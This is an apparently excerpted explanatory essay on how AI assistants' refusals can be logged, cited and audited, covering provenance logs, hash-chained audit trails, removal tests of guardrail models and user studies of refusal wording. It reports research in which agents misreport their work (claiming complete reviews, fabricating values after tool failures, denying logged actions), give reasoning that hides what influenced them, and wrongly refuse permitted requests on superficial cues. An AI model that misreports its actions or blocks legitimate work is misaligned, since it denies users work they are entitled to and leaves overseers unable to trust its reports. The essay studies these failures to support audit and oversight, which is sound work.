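ticket_list_copy  wasGeneratedBy     sync_1000
export_request    wasAttributedTo    sales_manager
```

Anyone who traces the verdict back through these links will find that the software used the 10:00 copy, which is why it missed an approval given at 10:30.

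The manager shouldn't have to read the graph. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2020), Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues use templates to generate sentences from it. Each template pairs a query, which picks out the relevant part of the graph, with text that has gaps for the results. A template for the customer list could find the ticket data that the check used, look up when the software copied it, and print "We looked for an approved ticket in a copy of the ticket list from 10:00."

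The team built its system around a simulated lender, in consultation with the UK's data-protection regulator. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The software rejects applications above 50% and approves those at or below 20%, and a simulated loan officer decides the rest. For applicant 48, who scored 35%, the graph shows that the model recommended approval and an officer then rejected the loan, so the applicant would be wrong to blame the algorithm.

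After a decision, an applicant can choose from a list of questions, such as whether the process was fully automated. The sample answer to that question is no. It identifies the officer by a staff number and lists four records behind the officer's decision: the application, the automated recommendation, a credit reference and a credit score. The answer cites log entries but no rule. The graph for applicant 48 contains the lender's 2019 policy on loan reviews, so a template could presumably have cited that too.

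Huynh and colleagues identified 13 kinds of explanation that data-protection law might call for and implemented eight. They left out three on fairness and bias because experts don't agree on definitions, and two because the necessary records come from human procedures outside the software. They also point out that the graph can show that the credit score went into the decision, but not whether the score made any difference.

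In a follow-up, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues applied the approach to credit cards and school places, building the graphs from logs the applications supplied. Developing each sentence of explanation took as little as two hours. They used templates because explanations required by law must be precise and not misleading, and generative AI can produce false statements. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that writes its own refusals.

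Neither paper tested its explanations on the people meant to read them, and the studies that have tested provenance on users are small. In *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020), 22 non-experts rated sentences generated from database provenance and found summaries easier to understand than fuller versions. This result favours a one-line log citation over a printout of the entry. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) had eight people check a language model's answers against source passages. They said the provenance gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, and they often used keyword search when they had no provenance.

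In *Understanding Provenance* (2026), 25 experts who saw the evidence behind predictions of tax risk rated their trust at 3.38 out of 5. The preprint reports 80% acceptance for confident, correct predictions and 72–80% for harder cases, and interprets the difference as a sign of appropriate reliance. But among 25 people, the gap between 72% and 80% is two people. None of these studies involved a refusal, so they are better evidence for the format than for any claim about how it affects a blocked user.

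### What traces of agents' actions record

An agent may make dozens of tool calls before something stops it, and developers usually record them as a trace. In OpenTelemetry's widely used conventions for generative AI, each model call and each tool call is a "span", or timed step (*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, 2026). The trace formats of Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's Agents SDK also have a type of step for guardrails, which can record a block.

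*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) checks what a reader could reconstruct from six trace formats, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What a reader wants to know | Formats with a complete record (of 6) |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | 6 |
| What inputs it had | 5 |
| Who was operating it | 5 |
| What it had permission to do | 5 |
| Which policy applied | 3 |
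| What state things were in afterwards | 3 |
| How the model reasoned | 0 |

The policy row matters most here, because a trace that doesn't record the policy can support a log citation but not a rule citation. The results are only a first indication, since Solozobov used one hand-made example per format and classified them with his own software. An example that omits the policy also doesn't prove that the format can't record one.

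Sometimes there is no policy decision to record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no control enforcing them. If clause 4.2 were only a line in the assistant's instructions, the assistant might still refuse the export, but the log would contain its message and no record of a check.

Traces also don't always show whose authority an agent was using. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that different delegations can leave identical records. For example, a trace might look the same whether the assistant opened the customer list for the manager or for her director, who may not need a ticket.

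Many systems also prioritize keeping the agent running over having a complete log. The logging framework in *AgentTrace* (2026) never lets a logging failure stop the agent, and Open Policy Agent drops entries that exceed a configured rate. This is sensible for monitoring, but a company that promises a log entry with every refusal would need to store the entry before sending the refusal.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

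An assistant's own account of what it did can be wrong, though asking for one is simpler than checking the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared the models' reports of what they had covered with the recorded tool calls. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent hadn't looked at every file, even though reading a single line counted as looking. Of those 774 reports, 409 claimed a complete review, 213 didn't mention the gap and 152 admitted it. A language model sorted the reports into these groups, so the exact split depends on its judgement, but the count of incomplete reviews comes from the tool calls alone.

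*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes behavior closer to the customer-list case. In 10–25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt, agents stated a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. Almost all of these fabrications happened when nothing in the tool's reply marked it as a failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate by an order of magnitude. Without that sentence, if the ticket lookup timed out and returned an empty reply, an assistant might tell the manager that her ticket had been rejected, even though the ticket system's log would show a timeout.

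*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 679 user reports of agent failures, 10.3% of the total, described an agent misstating its own actions. These reports are complaints, so they don't show how often agents do this. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) also found final reports in which agents denied actions that independent file-system logs had recorded.

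A record from other software can also be unreliable, because the agent may have supplied its contents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared, then created real calendar events from booking details it had never seen. The calendar's log would have recorded those events accurately. Similarly, if the chat model fills in `ticket_approved` before calling the policy engine, the decision log will record the model's guess as fact, so the value has to come directly from the ticket system.

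### Wrong facts and hidden names

Even a value from the ticket system can be wrong, as with the outdated ticket list, and the log will accurately record the wrong value. People seem good at catching this kind of error if they know the correct information. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 8,860 adults judged credit decisions about invented applicants. In one case, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that didn't exist, according to the applicant's profile. Between 92% and 94% of participants challenged the decision, depending on the explanation they saw. When the data were right but the algorithm relied too heavily on one item, only 59–77% did.

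The explanations listed the data behind each decision, as a log citation would, and none cited a written provision. Participants could also see the correct facts. The manager knows the correct facts only if she has heard about her director's approval. If she hasn't, she has nothing to check "no approved ticket" against, and she would learn more from an entry that also gave the source and age of the ticket data.

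In other cases, the manager may not be allowed to see the fact. Suppose the lookup finds a ticket in a colleague's name, and the security team has suspended the ticket while it investigates him. Open Policy Agent lets an operator write rules that erase or replace fields before an entry leaves the engine. It lists the affected fields in the entry, so readers can see that something is missing. However, the full value never reaches the central log, so an auditor can't check it either. It would be better here to store the complete entry under restricted access and generate the manager's sentence from a template that leaves out the name, such as "The ticket for this export is suspended."

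### Detecting an altered log

Suppose the 10:42 entry had really contained `"ticket_approved": true`, and the export failed because of a bug. An administrator who wanted the refusal to look justified could change the value to `false`. To make such edits detectable, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from outside the agent, links its log entries with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a change to even one character gives a different result. For entry number i with contents eᵢ, the system stores

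hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before.

If the manager's refusal is entry 500 and the administrator edits it, a program that recomputes the hashes will get a value that doesn't match the stored h₅₀₀. The administrator could replace h₅₀₀ as well, but entry 501 still contains the original h₅₀₀. To hide the edit, he has to recompute every later entry.

An administrator with full access can rewrite the log and still produce a consistent chain. The rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of a hash that he can't change, so *aiAuthZ* lets operators export the latest hash to write-once storage or a public log. They also need that copy to detect whether someone has deleted the most recent entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. A refusal could also include its own log entry's hash, so that the manager's copy of the message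 would expose any later rewrite of that entry or an earlier one.

A log can use a hash chain and still allow personal data to be erased. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive contents, not the contents themselves, so the company can delete the contents after a set period and still prove that it made a decision and what the verdict was. But nobody can then check the fact behind the verdict, so the company shouldn't delete the contents while the manager can still appeal.

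The overhead is small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, or roughly half a gigabyte for a million decisions. Open Policy Agent's documented log fields don't include a hash of the previous entry, so a company would have to add the chain in the service that receives the entries. That chain can't reveal entries that Open Policy Agent dropped before sending them.

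## Whether the cited rule decided the case

A hash chain can prove that the assistant cited clause 4.2 at 10:42, but not that the clause affected the verdict. A policy engine leaves little doubt, because it returns the rule that matched. A guardrail model writes a verdict and a clause number, and it might have written the same verdict even if the policy had not contained that clause.

### Correct but unfaithful, faithful but incorrect

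The manager whose expired account blocked her export received a citation of clause 4.2 that was correct but unfaithful. Suppose she instead asks to export the price list, which contains no personal data, and a guardrail model refuses and cites clause 4.2 because it misreads the clause as a ban on exporting any list without a ticket. This citation is faithful, because the model's reading of the clause produced the refusal, but incorrect, because the clause doesn't apply. This mistake is probably less harmful than the first, because she can look up the clause, see that it covers only personal data, and object to the model's reading.

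Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for chatbots that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their formal definition of a faithful citation is stricter than the one used here, because it requires that the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. The price-list citation would fail the second condition. For refusals, it is more practical to keep support and causal effect separate, because a company would fix a misread clause by rewording it, but rewording does not help when the model ignores the clause.

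### The removal test

Anyone who can edit the policy can test whether a clause matters to a guardrail's verdicts:

1. Collect cases that violate a known clause and that the guardrail refused.
2. Delete that clause from the policy and change nothing else.
3. Run each case again and count how many verdicts turn to "allowed".

As before, f(P, x) is the guardrail's output for policy P and content x. The test removes V, the set of clauses that x violates, from the policy and compares f(P, x) with f(P \ V, x). The flip rate is the share of refusals that become "allowed".

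Suppose a company runs the test on 50 refusals and 32 of them flip, a rate of 32/50 = 64%. The other 18 could have several explanations:

- Another clause also forbids the request, so the refusal is still right.
- The rule survives elsewhere in the policy, for instance in an introduction that says personal data needs approval.
- The model refused because of its general safety training or a word in the request, whatever the policy said.
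- The model tends to find a violation whenever it receives a long list of prohibitions.

The clause the model cites on the second run helps distinguish these explanations. If the model now cites a different clause that does cover the export, the first explanation is likely. If it cites an unrelated clause, such as one about visitor badges, one of the last two is likely.

The 32 flips need checking too, since some models change their verdicts after almost any edit. As a control, the company can delete an unrelated clause from the same 50 cases. If that flips five verdicts, only 27 of the 32 flips, or 54% of all cases, can be attributed to the violated clause. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a 64% flip rate is wide, from about 51% to 77%.

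To test whether a cited rule decided the case, the tester should delete the clause the model cited, which may not be the clause the request violated. If the model cited a log, the tester should change the logged fact and leave the policy alone. For example, if the assistant cites a missing ticket but still refuses the export when `ticket_approved` is true, the missing ticket didn't decide the case.

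### Results from guardrail models

Li, Zhao and Xiao ran the removal test on three models in their May 2026 paper on Latent Policy Guardrail. They deleted every clause that a case violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". In a separate test, they put the clauses in original, reversed and random order and measured how consistent the verdicts were. Reordering the clauses doesn't change what they forbid, so a model that applies them should give the same verdict each time.

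| Model | Flip rate after removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with explicit reasoning | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Not tested | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard-8B's developers trained it specifically to apply policies supplied by the user, but it has the worst flip rate. It has the best accuracy in the original order, though it also lost the most accuracy from reordering, 7.4 points. Li, Zhao and Xiao infer that this kind of training erodes a model's ability to reason about policies. One specialised model is limited evidence for that, but the result shows that a model's verdicts can be accurate while depending only weakly on the violated clause.

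Reordering the clauses raised GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy by 6.4 points. This gain is no more reassuring than DynaGuard's loss, because clause order shouldn't affect accuracy.

DynaGuard-8B's 36% is more puzzling given a third condition, in which the models received no policy and all three called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard still refused 64% of the violating cases when only the violated clauses were missing. The content alone can't explain those refusals, because the model rarely refused without a policy. The remaining clauses must have contributed, either because some of them arguably covered the case or because the presence of a rule list makes the model more inclined to flag things.

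The models' scores may not be comparable, because Li, Zhao and Xiao don't state whether a case counts as a flip if the model had already called it safe before the removal. If it does, a model that misses 80 of 100 violations and never changes its answer would score 80%. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9 with the full policy, so it probably missed most of the violations in this test, and those misses could account for part of its 64%.

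The models were also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Li, Zhao and Xiao were testing rivals of their own system, LPG, and published no flip rate for it.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests this by removing the violated clause from 182 cases that LPG had flagged as unsafe. Starting from flagged cases avoids the counting problem. Removing the clause flipped the verdict in 81 cases (44.5%). Other changes had less effect. LPG's verdicts were 92.5% consistent when the clauses changed order, and adding irrelevant clauses turned only 2.7% of refusals into approvals. The paper concludes, partly from chance-level results on a separate benchmark, that LPG reliably points to the right clause but that its verdict "barely depends" on what the clause says. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from the removal test alone, since the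 clause made a difference in more than four cases out of ten. But LPG would have refused the other 101 cases anyway, and a reader couldn't tell that from its citation.

LPG's training data may explain this pattern. Li, Zhao and Xiao gave nearly every training example a new, shuffled list of clauses, so the model had little chance to rely on the clauses' order. But when an example was unsafe, the list always included the clause it violated, so the model could learn to recognise bad content without checking whether a clause forbade it.

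*SingGuard* (2026) describes the general problem as a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed safety labels, and notes that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will judge the content afresh. Its remedy is to train on the same content under different policies, working out the correct label for each. For clause 4.2, that would mean training on the manager's export request twice, labelled a violation when the policy includes the clause and acceptable when it doesn't.

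### What a model's written reasoning discloses

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied, but gives no figure for how often this happens. Reading the reasoning therefore may not show which clause the model relied on, though it is easier than a removal test, which requires repeated runs. OpenAI chose not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning text so that developers could see how the model reasons.

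*ConsisGuard* (2026) separates two faults in a model's stated reasoning and verdict. The reasoning may misapply the policy, or the verdict may contradict reasoning that applies the policy correctly. A reader can spot both faults in the text. But if the reasoning is sound and matches the verdict, the reader can't tell from the text whether it played any part in producing that verdict.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that the verdict almost never changed when guardrails generated their reasoning again, and concludes that the model reaches a verdict before it writes the reasoning. Qwen3-4B's flip rate, however, was 18 points higher with explicit reasoning. The difference in tasks may explain this seeming conflict. The guardrails answered familiar questions, such as whether an input is harmful, while Qwen3-4B had to find the relevant rule in an unfamiliar list. Reasoning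 may be redundant for familiar questions but still matter for a company's own clauses.

Most of the evidence on whether a model's stated reasoning includes the real causes of its answer comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

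*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. A second method of classifying the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6%. These percentages are therefore rough and depend heavily on how researchers phrase the hint and judge the response.

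The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is harder to dismiss. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the responses influenced by a hint mentioned it in the reasoning, but only 28.6% mentioned it in the answer. For gpt-oss-120b, the model on which OpenAI based its larger safeguard model, the figures were 93% and 0%. An answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to explain anything. But a manager normally sees only the final message, so a company that wants to investigate a refusal should keep the reasoning too.

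Whether a model's reasoning records an influence on its answer can also depend on where that influence came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as identical text returned by a tool call. When answers followed the preference, the reasoning of all 15 models recorded a decision to do so less often if the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

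This matters for log citations because the result of a ticket lookup reaches an assistant in the same way. But a missing ticket is openly relevant, so a model has less reason to leave it out than to leave out that it fitted its answer to a user's liberal or conservative politics. The results therefore suggest where to look for undisclosed causes in an agent's reasoning, but they don't show how often a refusal would have one. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because disclosure got worse for information in the user's message.

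Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no hints added. Models trained to reason at length were unfaithful less often, but they still were sometimes.

There is evidence on the other side too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

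(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of a model's answers without its explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. With other language models as the observers, scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. So explanations carry some information about how a model decides.

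But 5–15% of them misled all five observers. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

A company could use the same approach on refusals. If the assistant refuses an export by citing clause 4.2 and a missing ticket, a tester can add an approved ticket and check whether the assistant then allows the export. Published figures for current commercial models are patchy. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which report some, measure faithfulness differently.

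### Sources that support an answer without producing it

A chat model that receives only a denial and then searches the Data Policy for a suitable clause is adding the citation after the fact. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for the equivalent in question answering, where the model already has an answer and attaches whichever document seems to fit.

The researchers looked for this in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, usually two to four words, and added it to a document otherwise unrelated to the statement. Then they asked the question again. When they added the phrase to a document that the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, the model cited that document for the phrase in 57% of cases. With a random document, the rate was 12%.

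*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from a smaller model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

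Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often a model cites the same document with nothing planted in it, a control that the earlier experiment lacked. This undermines another of Wallat and colleagues' results, a 55% citation rate for documents that the model had already cited for something else. In Khan and Bhuyan's version of that condition, the model had cited every document before they planted anything, so a high rate mainly reflects how the researchers chose the documents.

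With the control in place, and counting only previously uncited documents, the smaller model moved its citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. It's unclear how much of the difference from 57% is due to the model and how much to the counting, because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the old phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers.

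Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even the lower figures have another possible interpretation. The planted words are in the document, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to cite where the words appear.

Their other finding may matter more for guardrails. They tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited its sources more faithfully than the original model, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with a similar reward. Such a reward does not depend on whether the cited clause produced the judgement, so better verdicts do not show that the citations are more faithful.

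### Is an unfaithful citation worthless?

The case for calling it worthless can be set out in four steps:

1. People want a reason for a refusal so that they can find out what caused it, and then predict or change the next verdict.
2. An unfaithful citation names something that did not cause the refusal.
3. It therefore can't tell them what they want to know.
4. A citation has no other use.

The second step is true by definition. The third is true of the manager with the expired account, who gets her ticket and finds the export still blocked. It isn't true in every case, because a system might decide on some other basis that nearly always agrees with the cited clause. The citation would then still predict the system's decisions. Legal reasoning gives grounds to doubt the fourth step.

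Lawyers distinguish between how a judge reached a decision and whether the stated reasons justify it. A judge may form a view ten minutes into a hearing and find the supporting rule that evening. An appeal court will normally ask whether the rule and the facts support the result, and won't ask when the judge thought of the rule. Applied to refusals, the reply runs as follows:

1. A citation makes a claim: this provision, applied to these facts, forbids this request.
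2. Whether the claim is true depends on the provision and the facts, and not on what happened inside the system.
3. A person who has the provision and the facts can check it.
4. A correct citation is therefore useful even if it is unfaithful.

This is persuasive for clause 4.2, where the manager can read the rule and check whether she has a ticket. It is much less persuasive for "no export without a good business reason". If she can't tell whether that rule covers her request, she has to rely on the system having applied it sensibly, so it matters a great deal whether the system applied it at all. Wallat and colleagues make a similar point about legal and medical questions, where the documents are so complex that it is hard to check whether they support an answer.

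The law does sometimes consider causes. If an employer dismisses a worker for lateness, she can still have a discrimination claim even if she really was late, provided that the employer tolerated lateness in everyone else and dismissed her because of her religion. A guardrail could discriminate similarly by enforcing clause 4.2 against managers with foreign-sounding names and letting other managers export without a ticket. Every refusal would carry a correct citation, and only a comparison with the allowed requests would reveal the problem, so checking citations one at a time can't establish that a system is fair.

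### When two clauses each suffice

Suppose the Data Policy also has a clause 6.1, "no exports during the quarter-end freeze", and the manager makes her request during the freeze without a ticket. A policy engine that applies both clauses would behave like this:

| Clauses deleted | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| 4.2 | Refused |
| 6.1 | Refused |
| 4.2 and 6.1 | Allowed |

The engine applied both clauses, but deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a simple removal test would wrongly suggest that neither had any effect. Li, Zhao and Xiao avoided this problem by removing all the violated clauses together, but their method can't show what each clause contributed.

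A better test asks whether a clause matters once some of the others are out of the way. Clause c contributes to a refusal if there is a set S of other clauses for which

f(P \ S, x) = "unsafe" and f(P \ (S ∪ {c}), x) = "safe".

For clause 4.2, S contains only 6.1. The engine still refuses when 6.1 is removed but allows the export when both are removed, so 4.2 contributed to the refusal. By the same reasoning, so did 6.1. The number of combinations to run doubles with each additional violated clause. Conversations in SafePyramid typically violate six clauses, which means 64 combinations for each refusal.

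The argument that unfaithful citations are worthless is weak here if "cause" means a clause whose removal alone would have changed the verdict. Clauses 4.2 and 6.1 are each sufficient reason for the refusal, so removing only one would not have changed it. Under that definition, citing either clause would be unfaithful and therefore worthless, even though both are good reasons to refuse. The legal reply is correct on this point, since clause 4.2 forbids the export whether or not another clause also forbids it.

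But if the refusal cited only 4.2, the manager would get a ticket, try again and be refused because of the freeze. To be useful to her, the message has to list every clause that currently blocks her request. A policy engine can do this easily, because the Rego rule from earlier collects all the messages that apply. A guardrail model would have to find every violated clause, and current models are much less reliable at that.

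### A right verdict from a superficial cue

Suppose a guardrail model has learned to refuse any request that contains the words "customer list". At 10:42 it refuses the manager's export request and cites clause 4.2, which bars exporting personal data without a ticket. The file contains personal data and she has no ticket, so both the refusal and the citation are correct.

The legal reply is correct for this one refusal. The manager can check the clause and confirm that the ticket is missing, and she would be wrong to contest the refusal on the grounds of how the model reached it. An auditor deciding only whether the company was entitled to refuse would reach the same conclusion.

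The manager gets an approved ticket and asks again, but the model refuses again because her message still contains the same two words. When a colleague without a ticket asks to "save our client contacts to Excel", the assistant exports them. The citation led the manager to expect the opposite in both cases. It was a worse guide to the system's behaviour than no citation, since a bare refusal would not have sent her to get a ticket.

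A removal test would show that clause 4.2 didn't decide the case, because the model would still refuse after the clause was deleted. To identify the cue that did, a tester has to change the wording of the request but not the facts, for example by replacing "customer list" with "client contacts". This second test would also catch the colleague's export, which a review of refusals would miss because the assistant allowed that request and so cited nothing.

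## How people respond to an explained refusal

The sales manager gets one message at 10:42 and, without running removal tests, decides whether to accept it, argue with it or look for a way round it. Since 2024, several studies have measured how people react to refusals from AI systems, mostly by asking how satisfied or frustrated they feel. Any reasons given in those refusals were general, such as possible harm or a lack of information. A brief literature search found no experiment that randomly varied whether an AI refusal names an exact clause. The results therefore show the effect of adding a general reason to a bare refusal, but not the further effect of citing a specific clause such as 4.2.

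### A general reason compared with none

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of four refusal styles. One of its two studies covered requests beyond a model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that social policy restricts. The baseline style was brief and gave no reason. The others were factual, opinionated or diverting. A diverting refusal steers the user towards something else, and might be "You can request a ticket from the help desk." Participants found the baseline the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style.

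*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such differences can be. In the study, 480 people in the US each put two requests to each of four chatbots, for 3,840 request-response pairs in total. The requests sounded neutral, but each came with a harmless or harmful motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant might ask how to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to help a relative or to expose someone else's private conversations. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance. Each participant received four full answers and one refusal of each of four types, and rated every response on seven-point scales.

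The average ratings in the table come from adding the published regression coefficients to the score for a full answer. GPT-4o wrote variations on the sample wordings.

| Response | Sample wording or content | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Specific, complete information | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | General remarks without the useful details | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
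| Explained refusal | "I cannot assist with that because providing such information could potentially enable harmful activities." | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | A refusal with an offer of resources on a safer topic | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

An explanation closed 58% of the gap in transparency between a direct refusal and a full answer, but only 22% of the gap in satisfaction. Participants apparently noticed the reason, but they still didn't have what they had asked for.

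Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it did best of the four types. I'm less keen on it. They instructed GPT-4o not to say that the response was withholding anything, yet participants rated these responses about as transparent as refusals that openly gave a reason. The transparency score therefore measures how open a response seems, and a system can seem open by hiding the refusal. If the assistant did this with the customer list, the manager would get a spreadsheet with missing columns and might not notice. The assistant could instead export the company names, say that it had left out the personal data, and cite clause 4.2.

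### Explanations for wrong refusals

Half of Zheng and colleagues' participants had their harmless requests refused and their harmful ones answered, and the other half had the reverse. This design can show whether an explanation helps people tell a right refusal from a wrong one, at least if a wrong refusal means one that blocks a harmless request.

The paper concludes that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. That conclusion relies on individual regression coefficients, which can't be interpreted separately because any refusal of a harmless request also counts as a mismatch between the guardrail and the motive. Adding the coefficients for each case gives the opposite result for satisfaction with explained refusals, which was 0.62 points lower when the request was harmless than when it was harmful.

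The same calculation for ethical appropriateness is more worrying. Compared with a direct refusal, an explanation raised the rating by 0.69 points when the request was harmful and by 1.13 points when it was harmless. The paper doesn't test the difference between these gains, so it could be due to chance. But there is no sign that explanations made wrong refusals stand out, and if anything those refusals looked more acceptable.

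These ratings are a poor guide to which requests a system should refuse. Participants rated full answers to harmful requests about one point more appropriate than explained refusals, perhaps because the researchers had made sure the answers contained nothing harmful. The researchers also could not confirm that participants stayed in role, and someone pretending to be a blackmailer may judge the chatbot as an ordinary user would.

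A general reason such as "this could enable harm" gives people little to check. A log citation would give the manager more to check, but Zheng and colleagues' results don't show whether she would use it.

### Rare and frequent refusals

A workplace assistant may refuse the same person many times, and a reason that helps once may not keep helping. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people in the US. Each person rated responses to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and used an animation to make them appear live.

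One of the five groups saw nine correct answers, nine false answers and no refusals. Two other groups each saw two refusals, and the last two each saw four, with the remaining answers split equally between correct and false. The unexplained refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". At each refusal frequency, one group saw refusals that added a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". Neither reason involved a policy, and people reacted to both in the same way.

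| Refusals among 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason (1–5) | Satisfaction with a reason (1–5) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.18 |

The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not (p = .111). Nahar and colleagues also tested the difference between the two gains, and it was significant (p = .001). They needed this test to establish that frequency matters, because two similar gains can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

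They suggest that explanations can't compensate for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. The repeated wording may also have contributed. People who saw two explained refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. The same sentence may sound like a stock phrase the second time. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Both could affect a manager who receives four refusals citing clause 4.2 in a morning, although citing a log entry specific to each request would at least vary the message.

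Rare refusals scored below 2 on the five-point satisfaction scale even when they came with a reason. In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Across all 18 responses, average satisfaction was 3.21 with rare, explained refusals and 3.38 with no refusals, a barely significant difference (p = .049).

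Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that an occasional refusal makes a system's other answers look more careful. The five groups didn't differ in how accurate they thought the answers were (p = .791), how confident they thought the system was in them, or how they evaluated the system overall (p = .698). Explanations had no effect on the overall evaluation, which averaged 13 ratings, including "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable" but also "likable" and "useful". This average is the experiment's closest measure of trust, and the result suggests that a general reason can make a refusal less annoying without making the system seem more dependable.

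Nahar and colleagues found that responses varied with people's "need for cognitive closure", the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. People with a high need rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did, and they were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. A system that never refuses may therefore mislead these people more often than others.

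The researchers in this experiment assigned the reasons in rotation, regardless of what a model might have found, and all the questions had established answers, so the reasons weren't faithful. Satisfaction with rare refusals still rose by more than half a point. A company that chose its refusal messages by satisfaction score could end up with invented reasons and have no way of noticing.

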